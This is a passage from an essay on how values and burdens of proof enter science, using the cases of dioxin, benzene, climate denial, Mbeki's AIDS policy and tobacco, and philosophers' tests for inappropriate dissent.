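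The scientists then disagreed about whether there is a dose below which dioxin causes no cancer. At the middle dose, eight of the nine cancerous livers also showed signs of poisoning, so the cancer may have been a by-product of the liver repairing itself. On that view, a dose too small to poison the liver should be safe. But with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study couldn't have detected one extra cancer per hundred rats, and a risk of that size would matter a great deal in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't. A bigger study would have helped, but Douglas puts the cost of a two-year cancer study with just 200 rats at about $3 million.

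Jeffrey could answer that the pathologists should have reported the doubtful growths as doubtful, so that regulators could count them either way. They should have, and this would have removed much of the problem, but a long study involves many such choices. Ten choices with two reasonable options each produce 1,024 versions of the result, and somebody has to decide which ones to publish. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, similarly conclude that no formal method can settle all the trade-offs in research, though they concede that some versions of the argument from inductive risk fail. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

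Douglas argues that wanting dioxin to be harmless is no evidence that it is, and that values should count only in deciding which mistake to risk when the evidence leaves room for doubt. This leaves open whose values should count. A Dow toxicologist and a public health official could both follow her advice conscientiously and count the same slides differently. Readers could correct for this only if both said how they had handled the doubtful cases.

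### The benzene decision

Regulators had to decide which mistake was worse, a question philosophers could leave open. Benzene is a liquid found in petrol and used to make solvents, rubber and other chemicals. Since 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, had limited it to an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) in the air over an eight-hour day. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit to 1 ppm because benzene causes leukaemia. The oil industry sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980).

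Nobody seriously disputed that benzene at high concentrations causes leukaemia, but the evidence about 10 ppm was thin. A government study of two Ohio factories had found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia, although it wrongly reported that the workers had generally breathed no more than 15 ppm. OSHA's general policy was to assume that a cancer-causing substance had no safe level unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve without going out of business. The agency therefore asked for comments on whether 1 ppm was achievable rather than on whether 10 ppm was dangerous.

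The court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA could tighten a limit only after finding that the existing one left workers facing a "significant risk" of harm. In a passage that only two other justices joined, he put the burden of proof on the agency, which had to show that long-term exposure to 10 ppm was "at least more likely than not" to present such a risk. Justice Powell didn't join that passage, but he agreed that OSHA had to find that a significant risk existed and that the new limit would significantly reduce it. Four justices dissented.

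This is less favourable to producers than it may sound. OSHA didn't have to show that any particular worker would probably get cancer. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour could count as significant, while a one-in-a-billion chance from a glass of chlorinated water clearly could not. He also let the agency lean towards overprotection when interpreting uncertain data, provided reputable scientists supported its assumptions. But OSHA could no longer treat ignorance about low doses as enough reason to act.

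An industry witness estimated that benzene exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or about eight in 25 years. OSHA replied that one study had found seven extra leukaemia deaths among some 600 workers over 25 years. That rate would mean 350 deaths among 30,000 workers, which is far too high for 1978 because the workers in the study had breathed much more benzene. By OSHA's figures, compliance would cost roughly $1.3 billion over 25 years. Each death prevented would therefore cost about $150 million if the industry's estimate was right, and less than $4 million if the true number was 350. OSHA had declined to make its own estimate, and it was reasonable to ask for one because the plausible answers varied so much.

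The ruling also left many workers under the old limit until 1987, when OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again, this time with a finding of significant risk. The court had not decided whether OSHA must also weigh costs against benefits. A year after the first ruling, the US Supreme Court's ruling on OSHA cotton dust exposure standards upheld limits that the agency had set without doing so. OSHA still had to find a significant risk. The US Department of Justice recounts that in 1985 medical experts agreed that the dust in cottonseed oil mills was biologically active and recommended medical checks for the workers. The Labor Secretary nevertheless found too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would substantially reduce.

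### The case for protecting the public first

In the early 1990s two philosophers, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Carl Cranor, argued that society worried too much about false alarms and too little about missed hazards. According to Douglas, Cranor's *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993) estimated that missed hazards cost society more than false alarms. If he was right, the first row of costs in the solvent table is more accurate than the second. But an average over many chemicals doesn't show which error would cost more for a particular one, so defenders of the public also argue from fairness.

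One of their arguments is about consent. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes the risks people choose, such as eating fatty food, from those that society tends to impose on them, such as a gas terminal nearby. A firm can decide whether the profit from selling its solvent justifies the risk, but the people downwind have no such choice. This argument is strong for bystanders and weaker for workers, who accept a job and sometimes get extra pay for danger. Even so, workers can't consent to a risk nobody has told them about. According to the summary of Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* (1991), only 10 to 12 per cent of Americans would willingly live within a mile of a nuclear plant or hazardous waste site. Industry spokespeople put this down to ignorance and paranoia. But people can reasonably refuse even a small risk if somebody else gets most of the benefit, though the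 figure doesn't show that such places are dangerous.

Compensation is another reason to treat the two errors differently. Money can make up for a firm's lost sales but not for a death, and people who survive may not be compensated either. In the solvent example, 20 of the 1,000 exposed workers fall ill instead of 10, and no doctor can tell which ten the solvent injured. Each sick worker has an even chance of having fallen ill anyway, so none of them can show that the solvent was more likely than not the cause. Civil courts usually require this, so the firm could injure ten people and pay none of them. A firm whose harmless product is banned by mistake rarely gets compensation either, but it at least knows that the ban caused its loss.

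The solvent table adds the workers' losses to the firm's as if one person bore them all. *Economic (ir)rationality in risk analysis* (2006) criticises calculations of this kind because people use them to argue that someone should accept a risk whenever others gain more from it. In mainstream welfare economics, a greater gain to others isn't normally a reason for someone to accept a loss. The objection is a good one, but applied strictly it would rule out almost every road and power station, since these put somebody at risk for the benefit of others. It better supports making the people who profit pay for precautions than banning whatever they make.

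Defenders of the public also say that firms can bear losses more easily, because they can buy insurance, raise prices or sell something else. This is often true of oil companies but often not of small workshops. In the benzene case, OSHA estimated the initial cost of compliance at about $1,390 per protected worker in the rubber industry and $82,000 in the part of oil refining that makes benzene. But OSHA's policy already ruled out exposure limits that would ruin an industry, while there was no cap on a worker's possible losses.

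None of these arguments is directly relevant to the burden of proof. The best reason for placing that burden on producers comes from the history of leaded petrol, whose makers had little reason to look for harm while they could keep selling it. A firm that must show reasonable evidence of safety before it can sell a product has an interest in doing the research, though somebody independent still has to check it.

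### The case for protecting producers

The simplest argument on the other side is that people should be free to make and sell things unless someone shows that those things harm others. This argument is strongest when only the buyer is at risk and the buyer knows the risk. It is much weaker for factory air or car exhaust, because the freedom to trade doesn't include a freedom to expose neighbours to untested risks. Mill strongly defended individual liberty, but he still regarded trade as a social act that society may regulate. For poisons that also have legitimate uses, he preferred a warning label to a ban.

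A related argument borrows from criminal law, where we let some guilty people go free to avoid punishing the innocent. But a ban is meant to prevent harm, even if it feels like a punishment to the firm, and chemicals have no right to a presumption of innocence. People can also go on breathing in a chemical while the evidence against it is weighed. The comparison does point to a real danger, though. Officials who can restrict anything that nobody has proved safe can restrict nearly everything, and they may use that power carelessly or to favour one firm over another. Chief Justice Burger wrote that "perfect safety is a chimera", and Stevens noted that Congress had repeatedly worried about giving the Labor Secretary too much power over industry.

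Producers can also argue that when hazards are rare, many alarms will be false. If one in twenty solvents is harmful, about 62 per cent of the alarms from the 5 per cent test in the example will be false, as will about 82 per cent of those from the more lenient 20 per cent test. A regulator who bans every solvent that fails the lenient test will therefore mostly ban harmless ones. Such a policy may still be worthwhile if the missed hazards are bad enough, but the false alarms are a good reason to follow a first positive result with another study, perhaps with temporary precautions, instead of treating it as final.

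Critics of the 1962 drug law raised the most important objection to putting the public first, which is that the public also loses from false alarms. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely by trying things and correcting mistakes, so demanding proof of safety in advance blocks many discoveries that would have saved lives. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later argued that a rule against taking any uncertain risk would forbid regulation too, because regulation also creates risks. Sunstein's point defeats any rule that considers only one kind of mistake, but someone can count lost benefits among the harms of a false alarm and still conclude that missed hazards are usually worse. The lost benefits may be enormous for a new antibiotic but are close to nothing for a slightly cheaper degreaser with several safe substitutes,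 even if its maker would lose a fortune.

Wildavsky's argument depends on whether people can notice and correct their mistakes in time. Stevens made a similar assumption when he suggested that OSHA could set a limit, keep measuring the air and examining the workers, and tighten the limit if it proved too high. That plan is sensible for a poison that quickly changes the blood, but it protects workers much less well against a cancer that appears decades later, because everyone who worked under the old limit has already been exposed by the time the examinations reveal the mistake.

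## 1990s to 2010: climate, AIDS and the first tests for a false controversy

Stevens's plan to tighten the benzene limit later would work even less well for carbon dioxide. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries and is hard to remove if a limit proves too loose. In the 1990s the American oil industry nevertheless argued that the science was too uncertain for governments to act. At the end of that decade, South Africa's president withheld AIDS drugs because he doubted they were safe. Both disputes led scholars to look for ways to tell a real scientific controversy from one that only looks real to outsiders.

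### The climate campaign

In 1992 the US Senate ratified the United Nations climate treaty. Three years later the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, reported that human-caused climate change was "discernible". By 2021 it was calling the evidence "unequivocal".

Kuh (2026), in *Law and Climate Disinformation*, quotes a memo by the political strategist Frank Luntz, dated 1997 in her text and 2002 in her footnote. Luntz told Republicans that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus on warming, and advised the party to keep making "the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Diethelm and McKee (2009), in *Denialism*, quote a 1998 plan by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body. The plan called for recruiting scientists who shared the industry's views and could help persuade journalists, politicians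 and the public that the risk was "too uncertain to justify controls".

"Too uncertain to justify controls" is a claim about how much evidence controls require, and honest people could disagree about that in 1998, when the panel's own wording was still cautious. But the institute chose the conclusion before it chose the scientists. If someone picks ten scientists for doubting a finding, their agreement is no evidence of what other scientists think.

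*Manufactured scientific controversy* compares global warming scepticism with AIDS dissent and the campaign for intelligent design. In each case, speakers said there was a scientific debate when scientists overwhelmingly agreed, and they exploited norms of balance and appealed to democratic values. Mainstream scientists who refuse to debate seem to be hiding something, but if they accept, they help confirm that there is something to debate.

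### Thabo Mbeki and the AIDS drugs

In 1994 researchers reported that AZT, a drug that slows the multiplication of HIV, cut the risk that an infected mother would pass the virus to her baby by about two-thirds. According to *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* (Weinel, 2008), South Africa was about to start pilot programmes in late 1998 when the government shelved them to save money. On 28 October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki gave parliament a different reason. He said a large scientific literature alleged that AZT was dangerously toxic, and he urged members to read it on the internet. His interest had begun with a manuscript by Anthony Brink, a lawyer who had taught himself about AZT. Brink told Weinel he had written only about the drug's risks.

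Mbeki, then South Africa's president, went on to question whether HIV causes AIDS at all. *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis* notes that his advisory panel included Peter Duesberg, an American biologist who had long denied it. More than 5,000 scientists and clinicians signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS, but the government didn't change its position.

It was reasonable to ask about AZT's side effects, but researchers had already measured them in clinical trials and found that the benefits were much larger. The government also restricted nevirapine, a similar drug it could have had free, and obstructed a $72 million grant from the Global Fund, an international body that pays for AIDS treatment.

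Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, estimated the harm this policy did. They multiplied the number of AIDS deaths each year by the difference between the share of patients who could feasibly have got treatment and the share who did.

| Year | AIDS deaths | Treated (at most) | Could have been treated | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
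| 2000 | 270,000 | 3% | 5% | 5,400 |
| 2001 | 270,000 | 3% | 10% | 18,900 |
| 2002 | 290,000 | 3% | 20% | 49,300 |
| 2003 | 290,000 | 3% | 30% | 78,300 |
| 2004 | 320,000 | 10% | 40% | 96,000 |
| 2005 | 320,000 | 23% | 50% | 86,400 |

The total is 334,300 "lives lost", meaning deaths that treatment would have postponed by an average of 6.7 years. That comes to about 2.2 million years of life. A similar calculation for newborns gives about 35,000 avoidable infections.

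The figures for feasible treatment are the most debatable, because nobody could observe them. Chigwedere and colleagues chose 50 per cent for 2005 because neighbouring Botswana had reached 85 per cent and Namibia 71 per cent. Assuming that South Africa could have reached only 40 per cent lowers the total to 226,800, while assuming 70 per cent raises it to 503,300. Nattrass (2008), in *AIDS and the scientific governance of medicine in post-apartheid South Africa*, used the country's own Western Cape province for comparison and estimated 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007. The estimates for babies differ more. Weinel's rough figure is 105,000 infections in only three years, because he assumed that a national programme would have reached every infected mother from the start.

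The death toll was therefore very probably in the hundreds of thousands. But it counts deaths caused by a policy, and a government that fully accepted the science might also have acted slowly. Chigwedere and colleagues reply that money can't fully explain the policy, because the government restricted a free drug.

### Longino's norms and the problem of who judges

The philosopher Helen Longino wanted to know what makes a scientific community objective, not how to catch false dissenters. She answered that a community is objective when its members criticise one another effectively. Rolin (2021) lists the four norms from Longino's *The Fate of Knowledge*. A community needs recognised venues for criticism, such as journals and conferences. Its members must take up criticism, which Lee and Schunn explain as responding with new data, reasons and arguments and changing their beliefs where necessary.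 They need shared standards, so that a critic can appeal to something the other side also accepts. They also need "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, which means everyone qualified gets a hearing, but their opinions carry more or less weight depending on their ability and education.

Miller uses the second norm to test dissent. Objectors fail if they hold on to their view without taking up criticism of it. Duesberg seems to fail this test. One of his main objections was that HIV had not satisfied Koch's postulates, the traditional rules for proving that a germ causes a disease. One postulate requires infecting a healthy host and producing the disease, which would be unethical to do to people. But *HIV Denial in the COVID Era* recounts that some laboratory workers and dental patients were accidentally infected, and that these cases and animal studies appeared to meet the postulates.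 AIDS researchers had answered his criticism and expected the denial to fade away, but Duesberg went on to advise Mbeki.

Duesberg could have said that he had considered the answer and found it unconvincing, and it is unclear who should decide whether that counts as uptake. Miller credits this objection to the philosophers Manuela Fernández Pinto, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann. The majority could use that power to dismiss anyone it was tired of hearing from, and dissenters could use it to prolong any controversy for as long as they liked. Fernández Pinto's *Commercialization and the Limits of Critical Contextual Empiricism* argues that the way science is organised also matters, and that two of Longino's norms have serious limits as a guide to current research. Commercial secrecy is an obvious difficulty, because other scientists can't criticise a study that a company keeps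 in its files. A company that pays for enough new studies can also appear to be responding to criticism indefinitely.

Kirstin Borgerson defends Longino by separating the certainty needed for knowledge from the certainty needed for action. If officials can act before scientists finish arguing, firms gain less by prolonging the argument. This would have helped with leaded petrol, but Miller replies that readers should still be able to tell from Longino's account when a community may close a question despite endless criticism.

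Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that Longino's objectivity amounts to agreement on standards that depend on context. That would be worrying if a company could buy the agreement, and Philip Morris tried to influence it in the early 1990s. According to Diethelm and McKee, the firm promoted a code of "Good Epidemiological Practice" under which an odds ratio of 2 or less would not be strong enough evidence that something causes disease. (An odds ratio of 2 means that exposure doubles the odds of falling ill.) If a pollutant raised the number of cancers from 10 to 15 per 1,000 people, the odds ratio would be about 1.5. Under the code, no study, however large, could then show that the pollutant causes cancer, even if it caused 5,000 extra cases among a million people. No epidemiological body would accept the rule. In this case epidemiologists kept their standards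 despite the pressure, which counts in Longino's favour.

### Weinel's four marks of a genuine controversy

Weinel, a sociologist, wanted a test that officials could use before a dispute was over. He imagines waking up convinced that kiwi fruit cause lung cancer. He tells the press, newspapers find kiwi eaters with cancer, and campaigners demand a ban. Scientists deny the link, so experts and a critic disagree in public, but a government would be foolish to spend much money on the issue. Weinel proposes four conditions that a controversy must meet before policymakers take it seriously. If it fails any of them, he calls it counterfeit.

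The claim must have some continuity with existing science. It may be revolutionary, but its supporters must intend to keep as much of that science as they can. The claim that aliens, the Illuminati and the CIA created HIV fails this condition. In 2000 South Africa's health minister circulated a book chapter that made this claim.

The person who starts the controversy must also have relevant expertise, and Weinel thinks Mbeki did not. He had no training in pharmacology, had read selectively, and kept in touch only with scientists who already agreed with him. Weinel argues that people who learn a science only from its papers can't tell which papers the specialists consider worthless.

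Next, research or systematic observation must support the claim. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield told reporters that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. His paper in *The Lancet* described only 12 children and stated that the team "did not prove an association". Weinel judged that Wakefield had the expertise but not the evidence. The journal retracted the paper in 2010, two years after Weinel wrote.

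Finally, for a controversy to be genuine, experts must still be arguing about the claim. In 1992 the physicist Joseph Weber lobbied Congress against paying for LIGO, an observatory designed to detect gravitational waves with lasers. He said his own much cheaper metal bars were just as sensitive, and he had published papers to support this. But other physicists had rejected his calculations in the 1980s and stopped discussing them.

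Weinel's expertise condition doesn't require a degree, so informed outsiders can meet it. He accepts that the sheep farmers of Cumbria in England gained expertise through long practice, and he would listen to someone who had watched many kiwi workers die of lung cancer. Patterson would easily meet the condition, since he measured lead better than the toxicologists did. Carson is a harder case because, although she consulted many specialists, she relied mainly on other people's research, which is close to Weinel's complaint about Mbeki. It would be fairer to ask whether anyone competent supports the claim than whether the person who made it famous is competent.

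But that change makes Mbeki's case less clear. Weinel found one article in a peer-reviewed journal arguing that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits, published in November 1999, a month after the speech. After that, the claim had some formal research behind it, so the better reason for calling the controversy counterfeit is that AIDS researchers had long since rejected the ideas of the small group Mbeki was reading.

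Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether experts have stopped arguing. Physicists had refuted Weber mostly in conference talks, and little appeared in print until one of them published a rebuttal in 1992, which Weinel thinks was really aimed at Congress. A senator who wanted to know whether the argument was over would have had to ask physicists, many of whom wanted LIGO built. Weinel's conditions are useful for rejecting kiwi scares, but in close cases applying them largely means accepting the judgment of the experts whom the dissenter is challenging.

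He limits the damage by applying his conditions only to policy. He did not object to further research on Wakefield's suspicion. His conditions also would not have counted against President Mbeki if Mbeki had simply said that he preferred to spend the money on something else, because voters can argue about that without settling any scientific question.

### Diethelm and McKee's five marks of denialism

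Weinel mostly looks at who makes a claim and what supports it, while Diethelm and McKee look at how people argue. Following the brothers Mark and Chris Hoofnagle, they define denialism as using rhetoric to create the appearance of legitimate debate "where there is none". They then list five marks of denialism that a reader can look for in a body of argument, all of which appear in the defence of tobacco.

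| Mark | Example |
|---|---|
| Alleging a conspiracy | A Philip Morris report described research on smoking as the product of an "anti-smoking industry" that manufactured evidence |
| Fake experts | Philip Morris recruited scientists, whom it called "Whitecoats", to dispute the harm from second-hand smoke, mostly through front organisations |
| Selective citation | In 2008 Japan Tobacco International was still citing a seriously flawed 2003 study that found no such harm |
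| Impossible expectations | Philip Morris wanted researchers to disregard odds ratios of 2 or less |
| Misrepresentation and bad logic | Defenders treated doubt about a link with one disease as a reason to reject links with all the others |

This accurately describes the tobacco campaign, but it works poorly as a test because anyone applying it must already know that the debate is illegitimate. Diethelm and McKee define fake experts as people who claim expertise but hold views "entirely inconsistent with established knowledge". By that definition, Marshall and Warren were fake experts on ulcers until other researchers accepted their findings. The list also sets no threshold, since denialists may use "some or all" of the five elements. West (2016), in a guest post on the climate scientist Judith Curry's blog, calls the whole framing "inadequately testable", and he is right on this point.

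People who are correct can show some of the marks too. Anyone who said in 1960 that cigarette companies had secretly agreed on a plan to mislead the public was correctly alleging a conspiracy. Diethelm and McKee concede that conspiracies happen, but find it incredible that one could include an entire scientific community. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on how many people would have to keep the secret, which a checklist can't measure.

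The marks of denialism are more useful for examining an argument than for classifying a person. Selective citation is a fault whoever commits it, and a reader can find it by comparing the cited studies with a systematic review. But "denialist" is an insult that reminds many people of Holocaust denial. Some writers have since applied the language of denial to people who doubt the dangers of AI. Diethelm and McKee recommend exposing denialists' tactics rather than silencing them or continuing to argue about the subject, but this could leave an honest listener without an answer to the original objection.

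### Bad faith and money

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway described how a few prominent American physicists disputed the evidence on both smoking and climate change. Miller summarises the test that Oreskes defends: dissent is inappropriate if the dissenting scientists act in bad faith and acceptance of the consensus could cost them or their sponsors money. To apply it, we have to find out who pays the dissenters and what the payer would lose. We also need evidence that the dissenters didn't believe what they were saying, which usually means comparing their public and private statements.

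The fossil fuel companies had money at stake, and the evidence of bad faith has grown since 2010. Kuh cites a 2015 Los Angeles Times investigation which found that Exxon's scientists used climate projections to plan Arctic drilling while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. She also relies on a 2024 staff report by House Democrats and the Senate Budget Committee, and concludes that some fossil fuel companies clearly promoted lies about climate change. Kuh isn't neutral, since she sits on the board of a fund that defends climate scientists in court, but her claims are careful. She accepts that people can still debate each company's part and motives, and how far particular statements departed from what the company knew.

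The legal consequences are much less settled. By May 2026 plaintiffs had filed at least eighteen lawsuits, mostly in state courts. In January Michigan sued BP and other companies under antitrust law, alleging that they had changed their message in response to opinion polls instead of new science. Courts may have to decide whether the US Constitution protects the campaign as free speech. Kuh also thinks the campaign had a significant and perhaps central effect on climate policy, but admits that nobody can know what would have happened without it.

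Even good evidence about a company may reveal little about the scientists it supports. De Melo-Martín and Intemann point out that people do research for many psychological reasons, which makes bad faith hard to judge. Oreskes and Conway, for example, attribute the conduct of the physicists in *Merchants of Doubt* largely to hostility to government regulation. Someone with that outlook might sincerely believe the claims that an oil company pays to publish.

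South Africa is a more serious problem for the test. Accepting the consensus on AIDS would have helped drug companies sell their products, and Mbeki had no obvious financial reason to resist it. Kowalenko, in *Thabo Mbeki, Postmodernism, and the Consequences*, argues that postcolonial theory led him to distrust a "Western" consensus. Weinel prefers an explanation involving a scandal over Virodene, a supposed South African AIDS drug, but says that finding out what Mbeki was thinking would take a forensic investigation. If Mbeki was sincere, he passes the test, although his dissent probably contributed to hundreds of thousands of deaths.

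In 2019 Oreskes restated her position, accepting that industry-funded research can be valuable as long as scientists examine it critically, disclose conflicts of interest and deal with them where necessary. This is more reasonable than rejecting a study because of who paid for it, but Miller objects that it turns her test into Longino's. If the test is whether dissenters submit to criticism, somebody still has to judge whether they have, and knowing who paid them only gives that person a reason to check more carefully.

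## 2014 to 2021: philosophers propose conditions for inappropriate dissent

Tests of bad faith depend on what dissenters privately believe, so they can miss a sincere president whose policy causes hundreds of thousands of deaths. In 2015 Biddle and Leuschner proposed a test based instead on how the dissenters did their research and who would suffer if they were wrong.

They started with a case in which, by their account, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, offered scientists $10,000 for results contradicting the fourth report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Most people would feel that something is wrong with this, but the obvious explanations fail. Wanting a particular result doesn't set the institute apart, because most scientists want one too. A chemist whose experiment fails to give the predicted result usually suspects the experiment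 before the theory. The institute's political and economic motives don't explain the problem either, because impure motives can help science. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that scientists who want credit for being first will spread out over more lines of research than scientists who care only about the truth.

Biddle and Leuschner think dissent probably harms inquiry if the dissenters care only about money or politics. But a test based on these motives would miss sincere climate sceptics, and the motives are as hard to prove as bad faith.

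### The four conditions

Suppose somebody objects to a hypothesis, H. According to Biddle and Leuschner, the dissent is inappropriate if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Wrongly rejecting H would probably have severe consequences outside science, such as illness or death.
2. The research behind the objection violates established conventional standards.
3. That research shows intolerance for producer risks and exposes the public to greater risks as a result.
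4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different parties.

The four conditions are jointly sufficient but not necessary, so dissent that meets all of them is inappropriate, but dissent that fails one may still be inappropriate for another reason. Biddle and Leuschner did not try to find necessary conditions, and they doubted that anyone could.

Miller uses tobacco as the model case. People who wrongly reject the hypothesis that smoking causes lung cancer go on smoking and many of them die, so the first condition holds. On the second, Miller says only that the industry's denial relied on dubious standards. One example is that Philip Morris wanted epidemiologists to disregard any odds ratio of 2 or less, a rule that no epidemiological body would accept. That rule also meets the third condition, because it protects companies from false alarms by making some real hazards impossible to detect.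 The fourth condition holds too, because a false alarm would have cost the companies sales, whereas a missed hazard harmed smokers and the people around them. A false alarm would also have deprived smokers of a pleasure and tobacco farmers of some income, but the condition requires only that the risks fall "largely" on different parties.

Under these conditions, whether dissent about smoking was inappropriate depends on when it occurred. When Fisher suggested in the 1950s that an inherited trait might cause both smoking and cancer, he broke no obvious standard, and Cornfield's group learned something by answering him. The conditions classify the later campaign as inappropriate but not Fisher's suggestion, which seems right. But much of that campaign involved no research, and the second condition applies only to research. The "Frank Statement" of 1954, for example, was an advertisement. People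 can also attack scientists without doing research, as when someone stole climate scientists' emails and published parts of them out of context in the "climategate" affair. Biddle and Leuschner recognise this, but they concentrate on research because dissenters so often defend it as a contribution to science.

### Why it matters that a standard is conventional

The second condition comes from the philosopher Torsten Wilholt, who worried about a consequence of Rudner's argument. If scientists must decide which mistake is worse, a chemical firm can defend its use of insensitive rats by saying that it minds false alarms more than its critics do. Wilholt wanted to show that the firm was biased and did not just have different values. *The Limits of Conventional Justification* (Ohnesorge 2020) quotes his definition of bias as the infringement of "an explicit or implicit conventional standard" to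 make a preferred result more likely.

Wilholt's reason is that scientists have to rely on the work of people they don't know. Suppose two laboratories test a chemical that is as likely to be harmful as harmless. If it is harmless, each has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. If it is harmful, the first laboratory will miss the harm 20 per cent of the time, and the second, which uses insensitive rats, will miss it 80 per cent of the time. Both report finding no harm. The probability that the chemical is harmful is then about 17 per cent after the first report and 46 per cent after the second. A reader who assumes that both laboratories followed the usual practice will trust the second report far too much.

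A shared standard solves this problem by keeping error rates within limits that everyone knows. The exact standard matters less, just as people can drive on either side of the road as long as they all choose the same one. Wilholt thinks the standard is binding once the community has adopted it, even though it could have adopted another. For bisphenol A, the standard was explicit. Experts convened by the US National Toxicology Program had said that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance they are testing.

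But rules can't cover every choice a researcher makes. Wilholt adds in *Epistemic Trust in Science* (2013) that relying on scientists also means relying on them to have the right attitude toward the possible consequences of their work. In the later *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness*, he argues that trust in a scientific result is always partly trust in a group.

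Ohnesorge objects that a group's conventions can be bad. Drug companies leave unpublished an estimated 95 per cent of the results of phase 1 trials, the first stage of testing in people. Publishing them would make harms easier to detect without making benefits harder to detect, so the current practice is worse than publishing rather than a reasonable compromise between two errors. But a company that keeps its results secret is following the convention, so it isn't biased by Wilholt's definition. Ohnesorge would accept a convention provisionally and test it as soon as possible. For example, physicists once had to pick a thermometer fluid partly by agreement, but they later compared the candidates with one another.

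The history of leaded petrol supports him. For decades specialists treated the lead levels of ordinary Americans as normal, so Patterson, not Kehoe, was breaking the convention. Patterson's dissent would not have counted as inappropriate under the four conditions, because he showed no special concern for producers. But the conditions cannot be used to criticise a standard that producers have shaped.

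### How a poor objection slows science down

Biddle and Leuschner drew their conditions from the dispute over the "hockey stick", a graph of northern hemisphere temperatures over several centuries. In 1998 Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes published the graph, which showed a steep rise in the twentieth century. In 2003 Stephen McIntyre and Ross McKitrick, neither of them a climate scientist, said that bad data had produced the shape, but they had used an incorrect version of the data. In 2005 they argued that the shape came from the baseline Mann's team had chosen for its tree-ring measurements. According to Biddle and Leuschner, McIntyre and McKitrick got rid of the hockey stick only by discarding a pattern that contained the warming, which broke the basic rule of making sure that whatever you discard is noise.

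Climate scientists quickly dismissed these papers, but politicians did not. In June 2005 Joe Barton, who chaired the House energy committee, sent letters demanding that Mann hand over his funding sources, computer code and research history. He implied that he could compel Mann to answer, though he couldn't. Mann had to hire lawyers, and complained that answering took time away from his teaching and research. Congressmen then commissioned two reports. A National Academy of Sciences panel had high confidence that the planet was at its warmest in 400 years but less confidence about temperatures before 1600, much as Mann's team had acknowledged. The report Barton commissioned, written by a statistician and two associates, repeated McIntyre and McKitrick's conclusions.

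The academy's panel also advised against the baseline method that Mann's team had used, although it found that the method made little difference to the graph. McIntyre and McKitrick had therefore found a real weakness but greatly exaggerated its effect. Mill would have expected a poor objection to contain some truth, and scientists could have dealt with that truth in journals without Barton's letters.

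Biddle and Leuschner also suspect that such attacks make other scientists timid. Several studies found that IPCC reports had underestimated carbon dioxide emissions and sea level rise, and one scientist said she preferred conservative estimates because they made her feel more "secure". But scientists usually try harder to avoid false alarms than missed hazards, which could explain the underestimates without any intimidation. There is better evidence that Mann and his colleagues lost time than that other scientists became timid, and Biddle and Leuschner accept that the second claim needs more research.

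Either way, most of the damage came from what other people did with the two papers. Biddle and Leuschner admit that dissent meeting their four conditions would hinder knowledge only in societies where well-funded networks spread it and use it against scientists, not "in all possible worlds". The four conditions are therefore sufficient only if this fifth, unlisted condition also holds. A flawed industry study that nobody read could meet all four without hindering anyone.

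### Dissent that hurts producers

De Melo-Martín and Intemann doubt that anyone has found a satisfactory test for inappropriate dissent. In 2014 they rejected two older requirements, that dissenters respond to criticism and share some standards with their opponents. In their 2018 book *The Fight against Doubt*, they argue that a useful definition must reliably identify inappropriate dissent without including legitimate dissent. Miller reports their objections to the four conditions.

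They point out that some of the most harmful dissent goes against producers' interests. People who deny that HIV causes AIDS, or who say that childhood vaccines are unsafe, threaten the sales of the companies that make the drugs and vaccines. This dissent involves no intolerance for producer risks, so it fails the third condition. These cases don't refute the conditions, which are not necessary ones, but the test is much less useful than it first appeared because it doesn't cover Mbeki's AIDS policy.

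The gap extends beyond these two examples. The conditions were designed for dissenters who reassure the public, and almost nobody who frightens the public meets them. Wrongly calling a safe product dangerous is a false alarm, the kind of mistake that hurts producers, so a false warning can't normally meet the third condition, however shoddy the research behind it. Wakefield's study of 12 children therefore doesn't count as inappropriate dissent under these conditions.

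De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue less persuasively that doubt about global warming doesn't clearly favour producers, because it helps fossil fuel companies but hurts companies that sell alternative energy. But denying the harms of smoking presumably hurt the makers of nicotine gum, and that hardly excuses the tobacco industry. Biddle and Leuschner can reply that the relevant producers are those whose product is said to be harmful.

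Their remaining objection is that the two sides often disagree about whether anyone has broken a standard. One group sees a signal where the other sees noise, as happened with the hockey stick. Miller replies that Wilholt's standards are limits on error rates, so if the community has fixed a threshold, outsiders can check whether a researcher changed it. This works for a significance level but less well for the many choices that aren't numerical.

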